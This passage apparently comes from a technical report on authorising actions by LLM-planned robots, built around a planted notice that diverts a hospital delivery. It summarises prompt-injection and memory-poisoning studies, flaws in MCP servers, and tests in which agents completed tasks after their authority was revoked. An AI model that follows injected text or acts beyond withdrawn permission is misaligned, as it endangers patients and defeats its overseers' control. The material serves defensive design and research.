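In the model of Sandhu and colleagues, a session belongs to the same user throughout. Applying this rule to speech would give the visitor a separate session with its own conversation history. The nurse's planner would never receive the visitor's words as a command, although they might still reach it through another sensor. Staff would also have to start a new session when one nurse took over from another, which is inconvenient on a busy ward.

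Relayed requests cause similar trouble. If the delivery robot asks a second robot to finish an errand, the second robot may see only that a trusted machine is calling. Sandhu and colleagues note that a "user" can be a robot, so the second robot could give the first a role of its own. But that role may allow more than the nurse's does. RCAN's answer is to send the original scope along with the request and forbid it to grow. For a request passed from A to B to C:

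scope of C's task ≤ scope of B's task ≤ scope of A's command

Each robot can then lose authority along the chain but not gain any. The rule limits only the level of authority, so it would still allow a changed destination at the same level.

People relay requests too. Under the forum roles that Liu and colleagues propose for AgentRob, if an approved operator pasted a stranger's words, those words would carry the operator's role.

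### Tool servers that confuse their callers

The caller's identity can also be lost between the planner and the robot. Many language models reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call functions on a separate program, called an MCP server. The server holds the passwords or keys that the tool needs. A database or other system behind the server receives only the server's identity, so it can't identify the person or model that made the call.

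Suppose a supervisor logs in to such a server, and the server remembers the approval. Later, a planner working for a visitor calls the same server. If the server checks only that someone has already logged in, it will carry out the visitor's request with the supervisor's permissions, even without a stolen password or a persuasive notice. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. It is another form of the confused deputy problem.

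They searched for it in 6,137 publicly available MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software found each function that an outside caller could use and traced the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as running a program or changing a file. It then looked for a permission check along that path. When the code alone was inconclusive, the software ran the server and tried the call. A server counted as secure only if it checked permission for each call.

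The researchers judged 2,846 servers insecure, or 46.4% of the total. They listed another 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those 737, the share judged insecure is about 53%.

| Problem | Servers |
|---|---|
| No permission check | 1,279 |
| One check, saved and reused for later calls | 242 |
| Checks while running, but incomplete or based on shared memory | 1,639 |

These figures total more than 2,846, apparently because some servers have more than one problem. Popular projects were no safer. In the breakdown, only 23 of the 86 servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, are listed as secure.

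In a manual check of 100 projects, the software detected slightly more than 90% of permission checks and had a false-positive rate between 4% and 5%. An insecure server is open to attack only if an attacker can reach it, and some run only on one person's computer. Separately, the researchers found that eight of 87 popular MCP projects had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. None of this work specifically measured robot controllers, but a robot connected through a server that doesn't check who is calling it would have the same weakness.

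Huang, Dai and colleagues blame the way developers write servers, since MCP permits saved approvals but doesn't specify whose calls they should cover. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, is more critical of the protocol itself, noting that MCP leaves developers to decide whether to tie a session to an identity and has no way to exchange role permissions when a connection starts. A hospital therefore can't assume that a role checked at the chat window will still apply at the robot.

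The remedy is to bind each approval to a particular caller and check it again at every call. Because a language model may lose or misreport a user's identity, the surrounding software has to keep track of that identity. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) has that software decide which credentials each model process receives and withdraw them when the task ends. A planner working for a visitor would then never hold the supervisor's credentials.

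### Adding rules about place, time and state

Roles describe people's jobs, but whether an action is acceptable often depends on where and when it happens. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define attribute-based access control, in which software decides by comparing a policy with facts about the person, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings. A hospital could combine this with roles by requiring both the permission and a set of conditions:

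allow = (an active role holds the permission) and (every condition is true)

The next table, also an illustration, applies some possible conditions to the earlier permissions.

| Proposed action | Added condition | Role alone | Role and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's session sends a package to another ward | Destination is in the nurse's own ward | Allowed | Refused |
| Nurse's session unlocks the compartment in a corridor | Robot is parked at a nurse station | Allowed | Refused |
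| Technician's session steers the robot on a public floor | Robot is in the maintenance bay | Allowed | Refused |
| Nurse's session sends a package at 03:00, after a day shift | Nurse is on duty | Allowed | Refused |
| Nurse's session sends the package to Station 103, in the same ward | Destination is in the nurse's own ward | Allowed | Allowed |

The conditions reduce the number of actions an injection can trigger, and they don't require a new role for every ward and shift. They still don't specify the robot's current errand, so the permission check again allows the diversion to Station 103.

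Conditions on a permission also give an attacker more inputs to falsify. If a compartment unlocks only when the robot is parked at a nurse station, someone who can fake the robot's reported position can unlock it elsewhere. The permission check should get such facts from sources that the planner can't edit, and preferably from more than one.

*A Customizable Conflict Resolution and Attribute-Based Access Control Framework for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) adds rules of this kind to ROS 2, using a program stored on a shared ledger. It argues that role-based systems need reconfiguring for each new user, while attribute rules can cover new users automatically. That may be true of the ROS 2 security files it set out to improve, but not of roles in general. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's scheme, an administrator just adds a new nurse to the existing role.

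The framework also handles conflicts that permissions can't resolve. Two nurses may both be allowed to send the same robot to different places at the same time, and both requests would pass every check described here. The robot needs a separate rule for which request goes first, perhaps giving priority to urgent medicine. The planner shouldn't decide what is urgent, because an attacker could plant a notice that falsely marks a request as urgent as easily as a false notice that a station has closed.

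## How do session lifetimes and revocation limit damage?

A nurse's role permits deliveries for as long as the nurse has the job. If that were the only limit, someone who stole the nurse's login could use it for months. Systems therefore set an end time for each login and approval, and let people revoke them sooner.

### Timeouts, one-use numbers and revocation

NIST's *Session Management*, part of its 2025 digital identity guidelines, describes two timers. An idle timeout ends a session after a period of inactivity. An absolute lifetime, which NIST calls an overall timeout, ends the session a fixed time after login, even if the user is still active. Activity restarts the idle timer, while logging in again restarts both.

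Recommended session limits get shorter as the required confidence in a user's identity rises. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* recommends an absolute lifetime of at most 24 hours and an idle timeout of at most one hour at the middle of its three levels. At the highest level, the absolute limit is 12 hours and the idle limit is 15 minutes. *Periodic Table of Vulnerabilities Insufficient Session Expiration*, from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes web security advice, gives an absolute limit of 8 hours and an idle limit of 20 minutes as an example.

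Only the user's actions should restart a robot session's idle timer. A delivery keeps producing status reports and function calls after the nurse has walked away, and if the software counts these as activity, the session at the unattended terminal never goes idle.

Timers don't stop replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again. A recorded command to unlock the medicine compartment still has a valid signature the second time. To prevent replay, the sender puts a one-use number, or nonce, in each command, and the receiver rejects any number it has already accepted. If each command also includes an expiry time, the receiver can delete its number once the command expires.

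Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires, as when a supervisor closes a ward to robots. In the authorisation system of Chepuri and Srivastava, a registry lists each mission as issued, active, completed, revoked or expired. With all of these protections in place, a receiver applies this test:

accept = (valid signature) and (not expired) and (number unused) and (not revoked)

### What a shorter session prevents

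MDN's *Session management* explains that an attacker who obtains the identifier of a logged-in session can take it over. An absolute lifetime limits how long that access lasts. An idle timeout may not help, because the attacker's commands can look like activity by the user.

Suppose a session lasts for time L, the theft is equally likely at any moment in it, and the thief can't renew the session. The average time left is then L/2. The last column gives the chance that the thief has at least 30 seconds.

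| Session lifetime | Average time left | Chance of at least 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 95% |

The shorter session cuts the average exposure by a factor of 48. This helps against an attacker who wants to use the robot to follow patients all afternoon, but makes almost no difference against one who needs half a minute to open the medicine compartment.

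Expiry also can't stop the first harmful command in a live session. When the planner reads the notice about Station 103, the nurse has logged in properly, the approval is current, and the planner's new command has its own unused number, so the command passes every part of the test above. Expiry can stop the planner from acting on the notice with that nurse's permissions tomorrow, and the one-use number prevents anyone from repeating the diversion with a recorded command.

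### Clearing the conversation and the memory

Logging out ends the nurse's authority but doesn't remove the notice's text from the planner's history. If a technician logs in next and the planner keeps the same conversation, it can follow the planted text using the technician's permissions.

Long-term memory can carry the text across even when the conversation starts afresh. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the process with two equations:

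M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>)

c<sub>t+1</sub> = ρ(M<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t+1</sub>)

When session t ends, an update process U combines the old memory M<sub>t−1</sub> with the session record τ<sub>t</sub>. Before the next session, a retrieval process ρ selects material c<sub>t+1</sub> from the updated memory to suit the new task x<sub>t+1</sub>. The notice is part of τ<sub>t</sub>, so it can enter the memory and then the next prompt. Neither process takes the user's identity or permissions as input, so a new login does not prevent this.

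Tests on software agents show that this happens in practice. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), researchers hid instructions in ordinary outside sources and got two agent products to save them to memory. These injections succeeded at an average rate of 73.7% for OpenClaw and 66.9% for Claude Code. A defensive prompt greatly reduced them but gave limited protection once the instructions were in memory. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers planted false memories about users in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also found that prompt-based defences worked inconsistently.

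*Zombie Agents* (2026) found that cutting off old text in an agent's history, summarising it or ranking it for relevance did not reliably remove planted instructions.

Ordinary web practice can make the problem worse. OWASP recommends giving developers an option to save a session's state when it times out and restore it when the user logs in again. This helps someone who was halfway through a form, but on the hospital robot it would also restore the notice. A safer design starts each session with an empty conversation and reloads the package, its position and its approved destination from a record that the planner can't edit.

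Erasing all memory would also erase useful knowledge, such as which lift is out of order. *Zombie Agents* recommends recording where each memory came from and applying extra checks to actions that a memory has influenced. If the software records the source when it saves each memory, the robot could keep a report from the building's lift controller and discard a claim it had read on a wall.

### Finding every copy of a permission

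Revoking a permission takes more than deleting one entry, because a task may already have passed its authority to other programs. The central example in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is an agent that places a job in a queue. The controller then cancels the task, revokes the original login token and confirms that the local program has exited. All three steps succeed, but a remote worker can still carry out the job because the queue has already accepted it. The same could happen at the hospital if a supervisor cancels a delivery after the first robot has passed it to a second.

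In Zhu and Wang's remedy, the system first stops issuing new permissions under the old approval. Each service that could still act then installs a fence, a check that rejects work based on that approval, and the system accounts for every message in transit. Work with a separate, valid approval may continue, so cancelling one nurse's errand need not cancel another's on the same robot. If a service can't confirm its state, the system reports the result as indeterminate rather than treating a missing reply as success.

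The researchers tested the fences with jobs that were due to take effect after a cancellation. The jobs went ahead in all three runs without fences, but the service refused them in all four runs with fences, including one after a restart. The tests used no outside providers, and the method covers only services that the designers have registered. It does not cover physical motion, so a robot already driving would need an additional safeguard.

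Revocation can be incomplete, as in ROS 2, whose security extension uses signed permission files to control which topics each node may use. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, found that issuing a new file did not invalidate the old one, and that running nodes kept their previous access until they restarted. A compromised robot could therefore keep permissions that its owner had withdrawn.

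The project's website, *secure sros2*, reports that certificate revocation was added to the development version of ROS 2 in July 2022. Deng and colleagues describe the addition as documentation for a manual procedure and say there was not yet a complete, automatic solution. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) still lists the weakness, but it cites the 2022 study and reports no new test, so owners would have to check their own version.

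Permissions are easier to revoke if they end with the step that needed them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws a coding agent's access when a subtask closes. The comparison system granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both did equally well on the tasks. When the agent later tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten. By the same logic, permission to unlock the medicine compartment should end when the package is inside, even if the delivery will take another ten minutes.

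Commercial robots already have some of these mechanisms. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* controls which program may command Spot, the company's four-legged robot. Here, a "lease" means control of the whole robot or a part such as the arm, which is much broader than permission for one specified action. Every command includes a version of the lease, and Spot rejects commands whose lease is older than the newest one it has on record. If a person takes control with a tablet, the program that was driving Spot can no longer do so.

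The program that holds the lease must also keep sending signals to show it is still in contact. If these stop for too long, the lease becomes stale and another program may take it. But the first program regains full control if it returns before another claims the robot, so a lost connection doesn't by itself revoke anything. The lease also doesn't restrict where Spot can be sent, so a misled planner that holds the current lease could still send it to the wrong place.

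### The gap between check and use

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the robot acts. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, a supervisor might close Station 101 a second after the gate approves the delivery but before dispatch.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of this gap in language-model agents. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, their three countermeasures together reduced the rate of vulnerabilities in the agents' completed runs from 12% to 8%. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on the subject.

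Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested whether agents notice that they have lost permission. The agents worked on 18 office-style tasks with ordinary software services, and their prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without authority.

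| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. The three strongest models nearly always stopped when they received a notice in time. Only GPT regularly used the status tool, checking it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Qwen often sent its final command together with the preparatory one, so no notice could reach it between the two.

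A program outside the model can make the final check, but the timing of that check matters. In another experiment, one service held the approvals and another carried out the changes. Rereading both services just before acting caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn, but missed every approval withdrawn between the reread and the change.

The successful design made the check and the change one indivisible (atomic) step. The approval service issued a short-lived reservation for one exact change, and the acting service used up the reservation as it made the change. This blocked the late-withdrawal cases in all 15 runs and still allowed authorised work. The checking added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

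A robot's movement can't be a single indivisible step in this way. The software can check and dispatch a command atomically, but the wheels may then turn for another minute. To illustrate, let a robot travel at speed v, with t<sub>detect</sub> the longest delay before it detects a revocation, t<sub>start</sub> the delay before it starts to brake, and a its braking rate. The furthest it can travel after someone withdraws permission is:

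distance = v × (t<sub>detect</sub> + t<sub>start</sub>) + v² / 2a

The figures below are for a robot moving at 1 metre per second on a 60-second command.

| When the robot checks permission | Travel before it detects the revocation |
|---|---|
| Only at dispatch | Up to 60 m |
| Every second | Up to 1 m |
| Every 10 milliseconds | Up to 1 cm |

In the first case, the robot finishes its command without ever detecting the revocation. In the other two, it also needs distance to stop. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels another 50 centimetres, so checking more often than every 10 milliseconds would barely shorten the total distance. The calculation also leaves out any delay before the revocation reaches the robot.

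### An excavator that loses permission mid-swing

Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, 2026) built and tested a system that keeps checking while the machine moves. They chose an excavator because it's hard to stop well. Its arm may be swinging more than a tonne of soil when the operator closes the area where the soil was to be dumped.

The operator approves a mission, and the planner proposes an action within it, such as dumping soil at a given place. A trusted program turns this action into an exact motion for the machine's four controlled joints. If the motion passes the safety checks, a gateway issues a one-use lease for it. The lease contains a one-use number, an expiry time, and digital fingerprints of the action, the motion, the mission and the machine's state at the time. The gateway protects these contents with a code that only the holder of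 its secret key can produce.

At dispatch, the gateway goes through five steps:

1. It confirms that the lease is genuine, current and unused.
2. It compares the fingerprints with the action, motion and mission now in front of it.
3. It checks again that the operator's permission still stands.
4. It measures how far the joints have moved since approval, and allows a drift of about 6 degrees.
5. It marks the lease as used and releases the motion.

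No one can change the mission or revoke the permission between these steps, because the gateway locks both records until it has finished.

Once the machine is moving, a monitor checks every 10 milliseconds whether the permission has expired, the operator has revoked it or the mission has changed. It also checks that the joints are following the approved motion. If any check fails, the monitor requests a controlled stop, and the machine needs a new lease before it can resume.

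The software plans the stop as a new motion, which starts from the position, speed and acceleration planned for that moment in the original motion and brings the machine smoothly to rest. It tries stopping times from half a second to eight seconds and takes the shortest that stays within the machine's limits. It also curls the bucket back to keep the soil in.

The researchers compared 14 versions of the gateway on 552 attack cases and 120 legitimate ones. Each case sent commands to the gateway without moving a simulated machine. No version could have made an unauthorised dispatch in 48 of the attack cases, so the most cases in which a version could fail this way is 504.

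| Version | Unauthorised dispatches |
|---|---|
| No checks | 504 |
| Mission limits and physical safety, checked again at dispatch | 240 |
| Full authority check at validation only | 120 |
| Complete system without freshness checks | 72 |
| Complete system without revocation checks | 48 |
| Complete system | 0 |

The complete system also accepted all 120 legitimate commands. The version with 120 failures shows that an expiry time and a one-use number are not enough on their own. It checked at dispatch that the lease was genuine, unexpired and unused, but those checks could not detect that the operator had revoked the permission, that someone had substituted a different target or mission, or that the machine's state had changed since approval.

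Checks can also be too strict. One version required the machine's state at dispatch to match its state at approval exactly. It stopped every attack but also rejected 24 legitimate commands because the arm had drifted by 4 millimetres.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues then simulated a 30-tonne excavator with a full bucket in four kinds of digging conditions. In one test, the operator closed the dump site half a second after approval, and dispatch came about half a second later. Versions of the system that didn't recheck the operator's permission at dispatch dumped the whole load in the closed site. The complete system held the load and dumped it after the site reopened.

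In the hardest test, the site closed while the arm was moving. The researchers tried ten closing times in each of the four conditions. The soil figures are the largest amounts that landed in the closed site, and the other figures are for stops while the arm was swinging.

| Response to the closure | Misplaced soil | Arm swings back by | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after dispatch | 1.23 m³ | | |
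| Freeze the arm's target position | 0.24 m³ | 24.9° | 6.3 s |
| Controlled stop | 0.33 m³ | 0.05° | 2.1 s |

The controlled stop reduced the largest spill by 73%, to 0.33 cubic metres. That spill occurred when the site closed during the dump, with some soil already in the air. Without the curl of the bucket, it was 0.51 cubic metres. If the site closed before dumping began, no soil landed there.

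Freezing the arm kept slightly more soil out of the closed site than the controlled stop did, but the heavy arm overshot and swung back by almost 25 degrees. Freezing it also drove the swing motor to its limit for up to 3.2 seconds. Anyone standing beside the machine would therefore have good reason to prefer the controlled stop.

These results leave out the time needed to calculate a stop. The monitor's check took about a tenth of a millisecond, but calculating the stop took a median of 142 milliseconds, and the researchers paused the simulated machine during that calculation. A real excavator would keep moving, so its arm would no longer be where the calculated stop began, and during a dump it would keep losing soil. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel another 14 centimetres in that time. The software could prepare stops in advance or predict where the arm will be, but the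 researchers tested neither.

The loaded tests also used scripted proposals instead of a language model, so they measure what happens when permission ends, not how often a planner proposes the wrong action. The design assumes that the attacker can't reach the motors directly or tamper with the clock, the sensors or the gateway. If an injected command falls within the approved mission while permission is active, the gateway will issue a lease for it.

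Similar software for ordinary ROS 2 robots is at an early stage. In the robotics forum thread *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, a developer presents RLSOK, which is meant to check again for revoked approvals just before a command goes out. The published trial used mock hardware and sent no movement commands. One reader replied that they couldn't tell from the website what the program did.

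### The cost of short lifetimes

Short session lifetimes interrupt people. With a ten-minute absolute lifetime, a nurse would have to log in 48 times in an eight-hour shift. NIST warns that constantly asking for credentials encourages workarounds, which can defeat the purpose of asking. On a ward, a nurse might leave a badge permanently in the reader.

A robot can avoid much of this by giving different lifetimes to different permissions. The nurse's session can end without cancelling a delivery the nurse has already approved, provided the delivery has its own time limit. The table gives invented values for the hospital.

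| Permission | Limit | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's session | 10 minutes idle, 8 hours in total | The nurse can't make new requests; the approved delivery continues |
| Approved delivery | 14:30 | The robot stops delivering and asks for instructions |
| Lease to unlock the compartment | 30 seconds, one use | The lock needs a new lease |
| Movement command | Half a second, constantly renewed | The robot slows to a stop |

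The longest-lasting permission in this scheme gives the least power to a thief who has access only to the robot's side of the system, because the thief can't turn an approved delivery into a new request. The nurse's session still needs protection for its full eight hours. Supervisors could require a fresh login for actions such as recording video, but not for routine errands.

A robot in a lift may lose its wireless link, and a revocation can't reach it until the link returns. If its movement commands expire after half a second, even a brief dropout will stop it, but if they last a minute, it can keep driving for a minute after someone has withdrawn permission. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* advises developers to send Spot short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if the controlling program fails.

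Spot can also require regular check-ins from a separate stop program. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains that each check-in must answer a new challenge from the robot, so replaying an old one won't keep the motors on. The answer follows a fixed public rule, so it shows that a program is responding but doesn't prove who is running it. A ROS driver for Spot, documented on a wiki at Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH), allows nine seconds without contact by default before it triggers a gentle stop. At 1 metre per second, the robot could travel 9 metres in that time if no shorter limit applies.

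Stopping can be dangerous as well. Boston Dynamics warns that cutting motor power abruptly makes Spot drop, and offers a setting in which the robot tries to stop and sit down before the power goes off. A wheeled delivery robot can stop safely in most places, but not in a lift doorway or in the path of an emergency trolley.

The hospital could therefore approve a fallback in advance, such as pulling into the nearest marked bay with the compartment locked. The fallback needs a separate permission, because cancelling the delivery would otherwise also cancel the robot's permission to move out of the way. Software agents can use this kind of fallback. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tests, GPT, Fable and Sonnet lost permission to publish to a live system in 12 runs. In 11 of those runs, they followed their instructions and published to a separately approved test system instead.

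An attacker who can forge revocations could keep the robot parked in a bay all day. The gate should accept a remote revocation only from an authenticated supervisor or the hospital's own systems, but the red button on the robot has to work for anyone.

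## How can a robot check an action against the task a person approved?

The role, session and revocation checks would all let the robot take the package to Station 103, because none of them records where this package should go. To stop the diversion, the hospital needs a record of the approved errand and a gate that compares each proposed action with it. The planner can propose any action, but only a person, or a hospital system with its own login, can decide what the errand allows.

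### Fixing the task before reading anything

Researchers first developed this idea for software agents that handle email, calendars and payments. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In one, plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a tool call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

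CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates control from data more strictly. One model turns the user's request into a short program and never reads untrusted text. A second model reads that text but can't call any tools. The program uses the values the second model returns, but the first model never sees them. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks this record before each tool call. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), splitting the models stops an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, while tracking the values keeps the attacker's data out of sensitive actions.

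The program would have the hospital robot drive to Pharmacy Desk A, pick up the package, drive to Station 101 and release the package. The station number comes from the nurse's request, so the notice can't replace it. The notice could still influence a step that depends on what the camera sees, such as an instruction to take another route if the corridor is closed.

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens.

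Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, limit an agent's tool calls without fixing their order. A policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and a program blocks every call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which can compare sets of logical rules exactly, then checks each change. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

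A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any change that allows a new call needs approval. In the hospital, reducing the permitted stations from three to one would be automatic, but adding Station 103 would need approval.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when set to approve every change. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so the reviewer would not have faced constant requests.

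*Adaptive Evaluation* retested Progent with a weaker agent, Qwen2.5 7B. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and made about 15 times as many model calls. An attack designed to mislead the model that writes the policies succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to follow it.

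### When the notice is genuine

A fixed plan fails if the agent has to learn part of its task along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. It introduced 60 new tasks that all require it, and included legitimate instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the agent to log in first. The table shows the share of these tasks that agents completed when they were not under attack.

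| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% |

Agents in the test were also told not to ask the user for confirmation, so the results may understate what these defences could do with a person available. A hospital robot can ask for confirmation, but it shouldn't need a new approval each time it goes around an unexpected bed in the corridor. It would be better to set the limits of the errand and let the planner choose the steps within them.

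The limits must be narrow to be useful. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested increasingly strict gates on agents with tools for email, files and industrial settings. The table shows how often the attacker's action took effect in 156 attacks on each combination of gate and model.

| Gate | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
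| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Careful checks on each tool's arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Limits tied to the user's task | 1% | 8% |

A list of permitted tools resembles a role because it limits the kinds of action but not their details. Limits tied to the task stopped most of the attacks that this list let through. With these limits, the larger model still completed 99% of its ordinary tasks, and the smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% because the gate blocked some of its mistakes.

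### What the person signs

Chepuri and Srivastava's authorisation system, AuthGuard-R, applies task limits to robots. A program called the mission compiler converts the nurse's request into a structured mission with 13 fields. The table shows these fields for the delivery, and some of the values are invented.

| Field | Value for the delivery |
|---|---|
| Mission identifier | Delivery 4471 |
| Robot identity | Delivery robot 2 |
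| Issuer | The nurse |
| Task | The request in the nurse's words |
| Actions | Drive, pick up, carry, release, use obstacle sensors |
| Objects | The medicine package |
| Regions | Pharmacy Desk A, public corridor, Nurse Station 101 |
| Limits | At most 1 metre per second |
| Guards (conditions on the robot's state) | Release the package only at Station 101 |
| Expiry | 14:30 |
| Nonce | A one-use number |
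| Approval policy | One approver for ordinary deliveries |
| Version | The version of the mission format |

The compiler may use a language model to suggest values, but ordinary software checks their format, and the nurse has to confirm them. If the request is ambiguous, such as "bring the package to the office", the compiler asks which package and which office. It should also point out any permission that affects privacy or safety, such as recording video.

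After the nurse confirms the mission M, the system signs it with the nurse's secret key:

σ = Sign(H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))

Encode writes the mission as one exact string of bytes. The tag identifies the string as a robot mission, so nobody can reuse the signature for another kind of message. The hash function H turns the tagged string into a short fingerprint. Anyone with the nurse's public key can check that the nurse's key signed exactly this mission. The original request stays in the record to explain the mission, but the gate enforces only the structured fields.

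### The Station 103 proposal at the gate

The planner now reads the notice and proposes driving to Station 103. Planners may express a proposal as a tool call, code or a sentence, so a program called the normaliser first converts it into a standard form. The form includes the type of action, object, start, destination, numerical settings, tool and the source of the information. If something is missing or unclear, the normaliser must reject the proposal or ask for clarification. It must not guess, for example by substituting the nearest package for one it can't identify.

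The gate then makes these checks in order:

| Check | What the gate asks | Station 103 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Did an authorised person sign exactly this mission? | Passes |
| Expiry | Is it before 14:30? | Passes |
| Reuse | Is the mission still active, and not completed or revoked? | Passes |
| Robot identity | Does the mission name this robot? | Passes |
| Scope | Does the mission allow this action, object, place and speed? | Fails |
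| Provenance | Did each protected value come from a source allowed to set it? | Would fail |
| Approvals | Have enough people approved an action this risky? | Not reached |

The first four checks concern the mission, which the notice hasn't altered, so they all pass. The proposal fails on scope because Station 103 isn't in the signed mission. AuthGuard-R treats provenance as one of the conditions for being in scope, but the table lists the two separately to show what each contributes. Even if the proposal had passed every check, an independent safety gate would still have had to accept it.

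After the rejection, the robot can ask for instructions. If Station 101 really has closed, the nurse signs a new mission for Station 103 and the old one lapses. If the planner then repeats its proposal, the gate will accept it.

The identity check also stops the robot from passing its mission to another robot, which might be stronger or have a camera the nurse never approved. If the hospital wants robots to share errands, it needs a way to delegate them. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a similar system for software agents, lets an agent pass on a signed permission only for the same action and resource. The new permission can't allow more uses or last longer than the original, and each transfer reduces the number of further transfers allowed.

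The normaliser and the scope check have to be thorough, because an attacker can describe a forbidden action in an unexpected form. Aljumaily and colleagues prepared 33 such variants for their software agents, including disguised file paths and numbers written as text. A simple check of the arguments would have admitted 18 of them, a more careful check 6, and the task-bound gate 1.

### What camera text may change

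AuthGuard-R attaches a provenance label to each piece of information, and this label records the source but does not show whether the information is true. A policy lists which sources may set each field of the mission.

| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change ordinary mission fields |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted sensor system | Update facts such as the robot's position |
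| Camera text | Describe the surroundings |
| Speech nearby | Describe the surroundings |
| Retrieved document | Provide information, unless separately authenticated |
| The planner | Propose actions |

The planner may therefore take the notice as a sign of trouble at Station 101 and choose to stop or ask the nurse. The notice can't change the destination, because the camera isn't an allowed source for that field. Labelling each field separately lets the planner use camera text without treating the whole prompt as either trusted or untrusted.

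The same rule should cover facts that permit an action. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) requires that outside content never set an authorisation variable, such as one recording that the user has confirmed a recipient. If the robot may release medicine only when a nurse is present, it could confirm this with a badge reader but must not rely on a sign that reads "nurse present".

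A label is hard to keep once information passes through a language model, because the planner writes "Station 103" as new text, with no reliable record of which words in its prompt led to it. *Adaptive Evaluation* points out that a gate that sees only inputs and outputs can't observe this step. In Chepuri and Srivastava's tests, the test program assigned the labels, so the tests didn't show how a working robot would recover them.

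The gate can avoid the problem by treating everything from the planner as untrusted and comparing it with the signed mission. This works if the mission names only one destination, but not if it allows both Station 101 and Station 103.

Text that the nurse pastes into the request may also get the operator's label, even if someone else wrote it. The nurse's best chance to notice a wrong destination is then on the confirmation screen, before signing.

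### More approvers for riskier actions

AuthGuard-R requires more people to approve actions that could do more harm. A formula gives each action a risk score ρ, based on factors such as the place, object, force and effect on privacy. The hospital sets two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

| Risk score | Approvals required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ < τ₁ | 1 | Driving along a public corridor |
| τ₁ ≤ ρ < τ₂ | 2 | Entering a restricted area |
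| ρ ≥ τ₂ | t | Handling hazardous material |

In the highest category, at least t members of an authorised group must approve, so an attacker with fewer than t of their keys can't approve the action. Each approval applies to one action under one version of the mission, so a supervisor who lets the robot into one restricted room hasn't given it access to the others. The planner can't lower the score by describing the action as routine, because the normaliser determines the action's type.

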